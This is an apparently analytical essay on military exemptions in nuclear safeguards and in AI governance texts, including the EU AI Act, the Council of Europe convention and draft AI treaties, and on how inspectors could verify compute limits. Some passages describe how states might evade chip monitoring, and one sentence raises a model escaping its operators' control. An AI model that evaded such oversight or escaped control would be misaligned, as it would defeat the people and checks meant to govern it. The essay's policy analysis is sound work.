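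Shea blames the changes of government. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which included the Initiative, and President Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. Russia's representative to the IAEA tried and failed to get approval to negotiate an agreement. The experts' final report had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. As head of the IAEA's office, Shea had a stake in the technical work looking complete, but the later prototype supports his view that the method was feasible.

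The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* also describes a dispute about what each side would submit for inspection. The United States was willing to offer pits, but Russia had decided to melt its pits into 2 kg balls first and put two in each container. Russia kept the balls' composition secret, so they still needed the information barrier. American officials thought inspecting pits was much more significant, and they were right if the aim was to show that warheads had been dismantled. The difference mattered less for the ban on returning the material to weapons, since the balls also contained usable plutonium.

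Money was also short. Russia wanted $2 billion from other countries to turn its plutonium into fuel, but donors never pledged the full amount. This probably made Russia less willing to commit its plutonium permanently. The inspections cost far less, about $10 million a year by one unofficial estimate that Mayhew cites. In 1999 the IAEA's Board discussed how to pay for them but did not reach a decision.

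Mayhew thinks that the parties could have settled the remaining problems given more time, and that calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon. The governments had never agreed to submit any material, so they could end the project without breaking a commitment.

The technical work was less complete in 2002 than the ministers' statement implied. No instrument was finished, so inspectors could not yet have started measuring pits. But this does not explain why the United States left its unclassified plutonium under the old terms. Inspectors were already measuring that plutonium by normal methods and needed no information barrier. When the government put the Savannah River vault under safeguards, it said it intended to move the plutonium to a Trilateral agreement. It could have negotiated one without Russia, and that agreement would have permanently barred the plutonium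 from weapons.

The political explanation is therefore the strongest. Secrecy made inspections of pits slow and hard to arrange, but it did not prevent a permanent commitment on material that inspectors could already measure. India accepted nearly permanent safeguards on its listed reactors in exchange for foreign fuel. The United States and Russia would have gained mainly goodwill from such a commitment, and the two new governments seem to have valued that less than their freedom to change their minds.

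### Why the offers covered only surplus material

The United States could have permanently given up its surplus plutonium and still kept every deployed warhead, with plenty of plutonium for repairs and spares. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* estimates that the country's 5,045 deployed warheads contained about 20 tonnes of plutonium, while it still had 47 tonnes available for weapons, excluding what it had already declared surplus.

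Active stocks were different because the model agreement would have forbidden their use in weapons, so submitting the plutonium in a working warhead would have meant giving up the warhead. The governments could have designed a looser system for counting active plutonium while it stayed in the arsenal, but inspectors might then have learned where warheads were and how many were under repair. Neither government had promised to limit its stock of weapons plutonium, so inspectors would have had no limit to enforce.

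The inspections would have verified only the material each state chose to submit. Shea pointed out in 2001 that they could cap a country's capabilities only if combined with a ban on producing more material for weapons. Without a ban, a state could submit ten tonnes of old plutonium and make ten tonnes of new. Inspectors would also have needed to know how much material remained to work out what share of the total stock had been submitted, and neither government proposed to let them measure it.

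## Where AI laws and proposals exclude the military

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both exempt the military. Neither creates an inspectorate like the IAEA, but their drafters still had to decide where military activity begins and whether to leave that judgement to governments, as the nuclear agreements mostly do. Of three proposals for international AI bodies, one covers only civilian AI, one has no clause on military AI, and one applies the same limits to armies as to companies.

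### "Exclusively" military systems in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the general-purpose models on which companies build many of those systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found that of the jurisdictions it compared, only the EU legally obliges a model's developer to evaluate it. An exemption from the Act therefore removes more obligations than an exemption from most of the other jurisdictions' laws would.

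Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether or not anyone has modified the system, and it covers private contractors as well as armies. EU negotiators agreed on this wording in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change this one.

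Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains how the exemption should work when a system has more than one use. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

- If a company sells a system only for military use, the Act does not apply.
- If it sells the system for both military and civilian use, the company must comply with the Act. The armed forces' own use is still exempt.
- If an army buys a civilian system and uses it for defence, that use is exempt, even if the army changes nothing.
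- If the police borrow a military system, the Act applies, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

The closest nuclear equivalent to the AI Act's military exclusion is in the Euratom regulations for France, which stop applying when plutonium moves from civilian to defence use and resume when it moves back. The AI Act also stops or starts applying when a system's use changes. But software, unlike plutonium, can be used by civilians and the military at the same time, so the drafters needed the word "exclusively" to address such cases.

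For products with both civilian and military uses, the Act is stricter than the American safeguards agreement. The United States can keep a whole plant off its safeguards list because part of the plant makes naval fuel, whereas a software company with civilian customers must still comply with the Act if it also sells to a defence ministry.

Article 2(3) does not specify who decides whether a purpose is exclusively military. In practice the company decides first, because it has to know whether to comply, and the article does not require it to tell a regulator. A regulator that disagreed could ask for evidence. But the article preserves member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work, so a government could support the company's claim.

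The dispute might then go to court, where the government could lose. In 2020 the European Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a state ordered phone companies to pass data to its security agencies. The Verfassungsblog post argues that the AI Act's exception conflicts with earlier rulings, and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. In the Jason reactor case, however, the same court exempted military activities from the whole Euratom Treaty, although no clause required it. Judges could narrow the AI Act's exception only if someone brought a case, and few people would know enough about a secret defence contract to do so.

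### A model made only for a defence ministry

The military exemption in the EU AI Act has a gap for frontier AI. The Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, but the exemption mentions only AI systems, not models.

Suppose a developer trains a model for one defence ministry and sells it to nobody else. The ministry's finished system is exempt. On a literal reading, the developer must still meet the Act's requirements for the model, as long as supplying one ministry counts as putting it on the market. But the model could also be read as exempt, because the recital justifies the exemption by the member states' sole responsibility for national security, and that reason applies equally to a model. The literal reading fits the wording better, but a government that wanted to keep the model secret would argue for the other one.

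This difficulty does not arise when the developer sells the same model to everyone. The developer has to evaluate the model because it has civilian customers, so regulators also learn something about the ministry's copy. Nuclear inspectors cannot do the same, since measuring a can of civilian plutonium reveals nothing about the plutonium in a warhead. Regulators learn less about the military version once the ministry trains it further on its own data.

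### Two exclusions in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan but not China, helped negotiate it. The convention covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

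Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. If it doesn't, those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely, without setting conditions or giving states the option to apply the convention.

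According to the official commentary (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the defence wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from all the organisation's work. The exclusion therefore reflects a limit on what the organisation may do, and would probably have been included whatever the drafters thought about military AI.

The national security clause most resembles the exclusion in the American Additional Protocol, which also lets a government decline to apply rules that would otherwise bind it. The American exclusion requires "direct national security significance", while Article 3(2) requires only that the activity be "related to" national security. A payroll program at an intelligence agency might qualify under the convention, but excluding it would be hard to defend under the American wording. The defence clause is closer to the Jason ruling because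 it excludes a whole subject instead of particular activities.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticises Article 3(2) as a "blanket exemption". The criticism is fair about the exemption's breadth and about the state's freedom to decide what its security interests are. But according to the commentary, the exemption applies only as far as the activity concerns national security. The convention still covers ordinary police work, and if a system has both security and other uses, it covers the other uses. The condition about human rights law adds little, since the states are already bound by that law, but it does stop them from citing the convention as permission to ignore it.

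"Blanket exemption" better describes Article 3(4). The convention defines neither "national defence" nor "national security". If a military intelligence unit used AI to read foreign messages, its government could call the work either one, and would have good reason to choose defence because that exemption carries no conditions.

Article 3(3) could also help a military developer, although it isn't about the military. It exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could train a model under this exemption and then hand it straight to a defence ministry, where Article 3(4) applies, so the model might never come under the convention.

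The convention provides for follow-up among its members but has no inspectors who could check how a state uses either exclusion.

### One model with civilian and military customers

To see how the two texts differ, suppose a company in an EU country sells the same general-purpose model to banks and to the country's defence ministry and intelligence service. The European Commission (2025) has proposed that the EU join the convention, so assume both apply.

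| What happens | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Banks use the model to answer customers | Applies; the company must meet the requirements for general-purpose models | Applies, but the state chooses how to deal with private companies |
| The ministry uses an unmodified copy to plan air strikes | The ministry's use is exempt; the company's duties to civilian customers continue | Outside, as national defence |
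| The intelligence service uses a copy to search phone records | The service's use is exempt | The state may exempt it, but human rights law still applies |
| The ministry lends its system to the police for ordinary crime | Applies; the police must ensure compliance | Applies |
| The company trains a second model for the ministry alone | The system is exempt; the position of the model is unclear | Outside, as national defence |

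In the second row, the AI Act still gives regulators some authority over the model because the company also sells it to banks. In the last row, they could lose that authority. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny of its military work would therefore do better to train a separate frontier model, although training one would cost far more than copying the existing model.

Either text would be difficult to enforce in the fourth row's case, because the police might not know that borrowing the system had brought it under the rules, and the ministry does not have to report the loan. In the French nuclear accounts, by contrast, the civilian plant has to record material it receives back from defence.

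### Certifying countries or inspecting data centres

In August 2023, Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed an international AI organisation in *International governance of civilian AI*. As the title indicates, the proposal excludes military AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains that this organisation would monitor and certify whole jurisdictions, much as international bodies do for aviation and shipping. An IAEA for AI would instead monitor individual companies and computing clusters, and might inspect them.

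The aviation model also excludes the military, because the 1944 Chicago Convention, under which the International Civil Aviation Organization works, applies only to civil aircraft. The convention classes aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft. This boundary is easier to apply than a test of purpose because an air force usually owns and marks its planes, but a model running in a commercial data centre has no such markings.

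If an international body certified countries, each government would probably still decide which AI counts as military. The body would assess how well the national regulator worked, and the regulator would apply national law, including its definition of what is military. The closest nuclear comparison is the US government's control over its list of facilities eligible for inspection. But IAEA inspectors see inside the plants they select from that list, while a certifier might see only the regulator's procedures.

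Belfield proposes a different body, an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. He quotes the IAEA's Statute, which requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". His version for AI omits the military clause. Instead, his agency would ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner".

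The new wording removes the distinction between civilian and military AI, so nobody has to decide which kind a model is. Either kind could pass or fail, depending on whether it is safe and secure. Belfield instead uses the amount of computation in a training run, with extra scrutiny for runs above 10²⁶ operations.

Belfield's domestic rules require companies to notify governments of large training runs and to share the results of safety tests. He does not discuss a defence ministry that trains its own model in its own data centre, so it is unclear whether the ministry would have to report. His stated aim is to assure governments that no secret or unsafe frontier training takes place without their oversight, which suggests that military runs should count, but placing the duties on companies suggests that they do not. An exemption by omission would be wider than any clause in the nuclear agreements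 because it would have no written limits.

The omission also affects another of Belfield's proposals, a joint frontier AI project between the United States, its allies and leading companies, which he compares to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The project could pass its models to licensed companies or public agencies in the member countries, and the International AI Agency could oversee the transfers and monitor the recipients. A defence ministry is a public agency, but Belfield does not say whether the monitoring would cover one.

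Belfield's other proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from Article III of the NPT. Members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. The agreement is stricter than the NPT in one respect, because it exempts no class of importing country, whereas the NPT's export restriction protects against misuse only in countries without nuclear weapons. A registry would record who held each chip, so it could show that a military data centre had received some chips. But the proposal has no rule against such a transfer, or on whether inspectors could enter the data centre to inspect them.

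### A draft treaty with no military exception

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters describe the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses.

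None of the proposed treaty's 15 articles exempts the military, so its limits on training runs would apply to armies as well as companies. Each state would promise not to carry out training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. That threshold is about a twentieth of the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new international agency.

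The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. States would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, including those in military data centres.

The draft AI treaty's closest nuclear counterpart is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Both start by banning one dangerous thing rather than military use in general. Just as the NPT allows submarine fuel, the draft would let an army run an existing model to plan its supply routes. But the draft has no provision for exempting military chips, whereas states can take submarine fuel out of safeguards.

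The agency's council can allow exceptions to the limits on training. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, as well as other activities that the agency's head considers safe. That last category could in principle include a military project, but an exception would need ten of the council's 15 votes, so the country concerned could not approve it alone. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, would each have a seat but no veto. Together they would need five more votes to pass an exception, and the other ten members could pass one even if all five voted against it.

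National security appears only in the rules on how to inspect. The agency would vary its methods according to each facility's sensitivity, and a note to the draft adds that inspectors should not gain access to military secrets on the chips. This is similar to managed access under the Additional Protocol, with two important changes:

- The international agency decides how to adapt the inspection. Under the American protocol, the government can refuse access on national security grounds.
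- If no method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. A state that refused to let anyone learn what its military chips were doing could not go on using them.

The draft also lets the council order an inspection of a suspected undeclared site by a simple majority, with access within 24 hours. The inspected country must approve the inspectors, which gives it some room to delay, just as the United States can delay by objecting to individual inspectors. The agency can carry out at most 20 such inspections in one country each year unless the council changes the limit.

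A state that wants to leave this treaty must give 12 months' notice, cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. The nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, can take material out of safeguards and keep it for military use. These exit terms would be far harder to negotiate than a military exemption.

### What outsiders learn when something becomes military

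Nuclear agreements let governments decide what is military, but most of these agreements require some record of the decision. Only one of the AI laws and proposals has a similar requirement.

| Text | Who decides what is military | What outsiders learn about a transfer to military use |
|---|---|---|
| American safeguards agreement | The American government | The IAEA gets advance notice if material leaves a selected plant for an unlisted place |
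| Euratom regulations | The French government | The Commission sees the weight that left the civilian accounts |
| EU AI Act | Nobody named; in practice, the company or user first | No notice required |
| Council of Europe convention | Each state | No notice required |
| Belfield's proposals | Not addressed | A registry would show who holds each chip |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody, since military AI has no separate status | The agency gets 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer and can watch it |

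The two legal texts do not require notice, partly because they exempt uses, and a use can begin without any physical transfer. An army that already has a licence for a civilian model can start using it for targeting in an afternoon. Requiring notice of every change of use would produce many reports, and defence ministries would object to most of them.

It would be more practical for developers to give notice when they supply a model to a defence ministry. A developer knows when it signs a contract with the ministry or delivers a copy of a model, and it could report the number of copies and the amount of compute without describing the task. Neither the AI Act's exemption nor the convention's exclusions now require anyone to disclose this information.

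## Whether great powers would accept partial oversight of frontier AI

A duty to report military AI contracts would matter only if the United States and China first let outside inspectors into their civilian data centres. Great powers do sometimes accept partial inspection. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually let the IAEA into some civilian plants while keeping their weapons work closed. AI is a harder case because inspectors in a civilian data centre would be close to some of the host country's most valuable technology, while those in power reactors learned almost nothing about warheads.

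### Reasons to expect an offer

The American and British offers of 1967 were meant to win over industrial competitors who would otherwise have faced inspection alone. Belfield proposes that countries accept monitoring of their data centres in order to buy advanced chips, which could raise the same complaint. A data-centre company in India, for instance, would ask why its American rivals were not monitored too. The American government could respond by opening a few commercial sites at home, and it would give up little by doing so.

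Nobody has much reason yet to complain that AI oversight burdens only their own side. The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe as well as to European ones. Unequal treatment would begin with physical inspections, because inspectors can enter an American data centre only if the American government lets them.

The chance for inspectors to learn is a stronger argument for partial oversight of AI than it was for partial oversight of nuclear power. The IAEA already knew how to weigh uranium when it used American and British plants to improve its methods. Inspectors of AI would start with much less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the mechanisms it discusses vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A working data centre offered by a government would be a good place for that work, as the unfinished enrichment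 plant at Portsmouth was for work on centrifuges. Some of the industry wants the tools too. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support work on ways to pace automated AI development.

There is less evidence that a small offer would grow. The IAEA inspects hardly more sites in the nuclear-weapon states than it did in 1986. Coverage usually widened when a government wanted something in return. India listed more reactors because it wanted foreign fuel, and the United States opened weapons storerooms when it wanted votes to extend the NPT. A government that opened two data centres to inspectors in 2027 might well likewise still have only two open in 2060.

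### Four objections and the best replies

**The most dangerous systems may belong to the great powers.** The IAEA can inspect little in the nuclear-weapon states without undermining the NPT, because those states are known to have bombs and the treaty was mainly meant to stop other countries from getting them. With frontier AI, the harm might start in the leading developers' own data centres, for example if a model escaped its operators' control. An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers would then allow the least inspection in the countries where the risk was greatest.

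Private companies train the leading AI models, so inspectors in civilian data centres would reach many of the systems that worry people, whereas inspectors in civilian nuclear plants never reached a warhead. This advantage lasts only as long as the work stays with those companies. A government that disliked the inspections could move a training run to a defence site, and a military exemption would make the move lawful.

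**Civilian and military work may share models and data centres.** India could divide its reactors into a civilian list open to inspectors and a military list closed to them because each reactor stood in one place and had one owner. A government that divided data centres the same way would have to put shared ones on one list or the other. Its armed forces would object to inspections of shared sites, but exempting those sites would let a company close one to inspectors by signing a single defence contract.

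It would be better to divide the work inside the data centre. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips and its operator declares that 20,000 are doing defence work this month. Inspectors could check the other 30,000 and confirm that the defence share had not grown. The Euratom regulations take roughly this approach to French plants that handle both civilian and defence material. However, the armed forces would have to reveal how much compute they rent, which they may consider secret.

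**Model weights can be copied.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Inspectors can't account for weights the way they account for plutonium, because someone can copy them without removing the original.

Inspectors should watch the training run, which needs a large number of chips for weeks or months. Evaluating one copy of a model also lets them learn something about every unmodified copy. But they have to find the run while it is still going on. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if inspectors detect a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied, they have information but no warning. The IAEA set how often inspectors must visit with a comparable deadline in mind, but diverted plutonium can at least be recovered.

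The most serious objection is that no wider group of states has accepted stricter duties on AI, or is about to. The offers of 1967 were concessions to countries that were about to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. If the United States or China made a similar offer on AI, it would have no such group to persuade.

Countries might accept obligations in return for a benefit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both help their members with peaceful technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications. India made a bargain of this kind, which produced firmer commitments than any of the voluntary offers.

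The other reply is that the United States and China could make the offers to each other, because each wants warning of what the other is building. This would need no wider treaty, but it would make a military exemption harder to accept. West German manufacturers could ignore American weapons plants because they cared about their competitors' factories. The Chinese government would care most about American military AI, so an offer limited to commercial data centres would be worth much less to it.

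### What inspectors could say about 15% of the chips

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 AI chips. It offers the sites that hold 700,000 of them to an international agency for inspection and excludes the sites with the other 300,000 on national security grounds. The agency selects sites holding 150,000 chips, or 15% of the state's total. It wants to know whether anyone in the country has carried out an undeclared training run that needs 100,000 chips.

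Such a run could take about 29 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield proposes extra scrutiny, in 2.5 million seconds. If inspectors came only once every 90 days, about two-thirds of such runs would start and finish between visits, so the agency would need continuous records from the chips.

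With those records, the agency could say that no undeclared run of this size took place at the selected sites, but it could say very little about the country as a whole. The offered sites it did not select hold 550,000 chips, enough for five such runs at once, and the excluded chips are enough for three more. A run could also be spread over several sites, so that the agency saw 50,000 of its chips in use but not the other 50,000.

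The agency might not know that it was monitoring 15%. If the state kept the number of excluded chips secret, the agency could report only that it had selected 150,000 of the 700,000 chips the state offered, which is 21%.

More inspectors would help only up to a point, because the size of the exclusion would limit what the agency could conclude more than the number of inspectors would. To rule out a run that needs 100,000 chips, the agency would have to leave fewer than 100,000 unmonitored in the whole country. Even if it selected every offered site for inspection, 300,000 would remain unmonitored.

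Changing the selection without warning would make better use of the same staff at the offered sites. Suppose the state offers 14 data centres with 50,000 chips each, the agency can monitor three, and a hidden run would need two. If the state knows in advance which three the agency has picked, it can use two others without being detected. If the agency picks at random after the run has begun, the chance that it misses both is (12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (14 × 13 × 12), or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of finding at least one. A second random pick during the same run would raise that to about 63%. The state could still avoid this risk by using an excluded site.

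More information about the excluded sites would change what the agency could say:

| What the state provides | What the agency could say about a run on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Access to the selected sites only | None took place at those sites |
| Also the total number of excluded chips | The excluded sites have room for three such runs at once |
| Also a record of every chip that moves in or out of an excluded site | That room has grown or shrunk since the last report |
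| Also records of how the excluded chips were used | Whether one took place at the excluded sites |

A declared total of the chips at excluded sites would be most useful if it were small. If those sites had only 80,000 chips, a run that needed 100,000 at once would not fit there. But if the developer could adapt the run to fewer chips, 80,000 could finish it in 36 days instead of 29. A limit on computation would therefore work better than a limit on the number of chips.

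The agency would also need some way to check the total. Even a figure reported in good faith can be wrong, as the gap in the British defence ministry's own plutonium records showed.

By tracking transfers, the agency could keep its count of excluded chips up to date without entering excluded sites. Suppose the state declares 80,000 excluded chips in January and the agency then sees 60,000 leave a selected site for an excluded one. The total would now be 140,000, and the agency could warn other governments that a run using 100,000 chips had become possible.

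*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would verify limits on training by tracking AI chips. The tracking would have to start at the factory, because a country that makes its own chips could otherwise send new ones straight to its military, and the records of its civilian data centres would show no transfer. The two governments would find a count of chips easier to accept than access to the machines, and for a military site a count may be the most that inspectors could get. Inspectors might then know that a site held 140,000 chips, but not whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

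### How monitoring exposes secrets

Continuous records from the chips would give the agency much better evidence but would also reveal more about the chips' owner. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that this problem gets worse as monitoring improves.

By early 1963, in talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union had proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The right number depended on how much doubt each government would accept, so technical measurements could not settle it. The two governments failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

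Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with lists of chips. To check that a run stayed below that size, the secretariat might ask how the chips were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

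Daley draws here on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. An AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but like the fermenter it has both civilian and military uses, and inspecting the inside could expose secrets.

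According to Daley, each attempt to resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy can make another problem worse. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves them with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. AI speeds up this cycle because better analysis of the records can reveal secrets as well as a hidden training run. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might extract from today's records with better tools in five years.

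Opponents of an agreement can base their case on real technical problems. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but using it unnoticed depended on the geology and on hiding the construction work. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how political actors decide how much risk is acceptable and sometimes exploit genuine technical uncertainty. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every conceivable method of splitting up a training run as proof that the agreement could not work.

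Nuclear inspectors have sometimes avoided this problem, as with the short-notice visits at Portsmouth. Daley is right that governments set the number of visits through political bargaining, but they did reach an agreement. However, the plant was unfinished, and the owners of a running AI data centre would have more to lose.

A military exemption could also make agreement possible. In 1963, negotiators dropped underground testing, the part of the nuclear test ban that was hardest to verify, and agreed on the rest. Exempting military data centres would similarly remove the sites with the most sensitive secrets, and governments could then accept closer monitoring of the others. The drawback would be clear from the start, because governments would presumably keep training models at the exempt sites, just as the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground after 1963.

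Daley's argument also assumes that each side would rather have warning of the other's progress than keep the chance to surprise it, which he accepts may be false. If a government believed that a large enough lead in AI would be permanent, it would lose by letting a rival see how far ahead it was, however the inspections were designed, though the trailing country would welcome them. The five nuclear-weapon states did not face this choice, because none of them could have gained a decisive lead over the others by keeping inspectors out of a civilian power station.

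### What privacy-preserving checks could settle

Privacy-preserving checks are meant to let inspectors confirm one fact about a computer's work without seeing the rest. The information barrier that Russia, the United States and the IAEA designed for plutonium did something similar with a green light. For AI, a check might work like this:

1. Each chip keeps a signed record of the work it does, which the owner cannot alter without leaving a trace.
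2. The owner's software adds up the operations in each training run and compares the total with the agreed limit.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that lets someone else confirm the result without seeing the records behind it.
4. The agency checks the proof and learns only whether the run stayed within the limit.

If the system worked, inspectors would not need the model's weights, the training data or the customer's name. A company could prove that a cluster it shares with a defence ministry had carried out no large undeclared run for anybody, without the ministry having to say what it was doing there. Governments could then do without an exemption for shared data centres, and perhaps exempt fewer purely military ones.

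The proof covers only the records that go into it, so it misses any chip that keeps no record or sits in an undeclared data centre. In the example with 1,000,000 chips, perfect proofs from the selected sites would still leave 850,000 chips unexamined. Inspectors therefore need an inventory of chips as well as the proofs.

They also need to trust the hardware. If the owner has tampered with the part that signs the records, a valid proof will still confirm a false total. The designers of the plutonium instrument faced the same problem. It is harder in one way for AI chips, because an agreement might cover a million of them instead of a few instruments.

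Yes-or-no answers can reveal more than they seem to. If the agency asks every day whether a certain data centre is doing a large training run, after a year it knows when each run started, how long it lasted and how often the machines broke down. Daley warns that rivals could combine these answers with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. The agency could ask once a month instead, but a 29-day run might then start and finish between two questions.

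Daley wants designers to measure this leakage before governments agree to anything, and to give the inspected side evidence of what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this property "filterability". He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. He treats that as conjecture, and his caution is justified because monitoring a million chips is a much larger problem than six test tasks.

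Some disagreements would remain even with perfect checks. A proof can show how many operations a training run took but not what the finished model can do. Better algorithms may let a developer stay under the limit and still produce a model the limit was supposed to prevent, and models can gain abilities from extra computation after training. The operations also would not show whether the work was military, because training a model for a bank and for an army can involve the same calculations. An agreement that exempted military work would have to rely on the owner's declarations, as Euratom's inspectors do for plutonium assigned to defence.

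Governments would also still have to decide how much risk to accept and what to do when a check failed. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments harden their negotiating positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, which is surely correct, since the chips tested at the start of a two-decade effort would be obsolete long before it ended.

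### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some writers think the nuclear model is a bad place to start. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Sceptics also point out that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology, while businesses throughout the economy use AI. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

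These differences count heavily against a treaty that would allow frontier AI in some countries and forbid it in others, but less against a voluntary offer. The example of ten inspected facilities in the nuclear-weapon states would not raise expectations too high, and a government that offered to open three data centres could still regulate AI in hospitals.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) is also sceptical, although it calls the IAEA extraordinarily successful at safeguards, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The success it describes was in countries without nuclear weapons, and people who cite the IAEA's record to support an "IAEA for AI" usually mean this part of its work too. Success in those countries is poor evidence for what inspectors could achieve in the United States or China, which have only ever accepted the weaker kind of agreement.

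RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes another difference, which is that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear war meant, while AI has had no comparable disaster. It adds that the usual story, in which the shock persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is too simple. The voluntary offers support this second point, since they came 22 years after Hiroshima and had more to do with commercial complaints than with fear. Governments may not need a catastrophe before they open some data centres to inspection, but they will need some other reason to do so.

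FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a Finnish briefing paper, defends a looser use of the comparison, arguing that arms control concepts can still help with AI safety and that past nuclear races are a warning about unrestrained competition. Daley similarly borrows the methods of arms control without assuming that the strategic situation is the same. Used this way, the nuclear cases can suggest what an agreement should specify, such as who draws up the list of sites and whether the state must report withdrawals, but they are less reliable as evidence that governments will sign one.

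### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at three summits in 2026, but neither has publicly offered a data centre for inspection. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had not yet issued a parallel statement.

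Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought in July that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now. He recommended "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and the countries share methods for testing models and information about threats. Officials would not have to trust each other, because asking detailed questions often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. These exchanges may well be useful, but the American government would learn from them how well Chinese officials understood a danger, not whether a particular laboratory was following the rules.

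The most concrete step so far came on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty.

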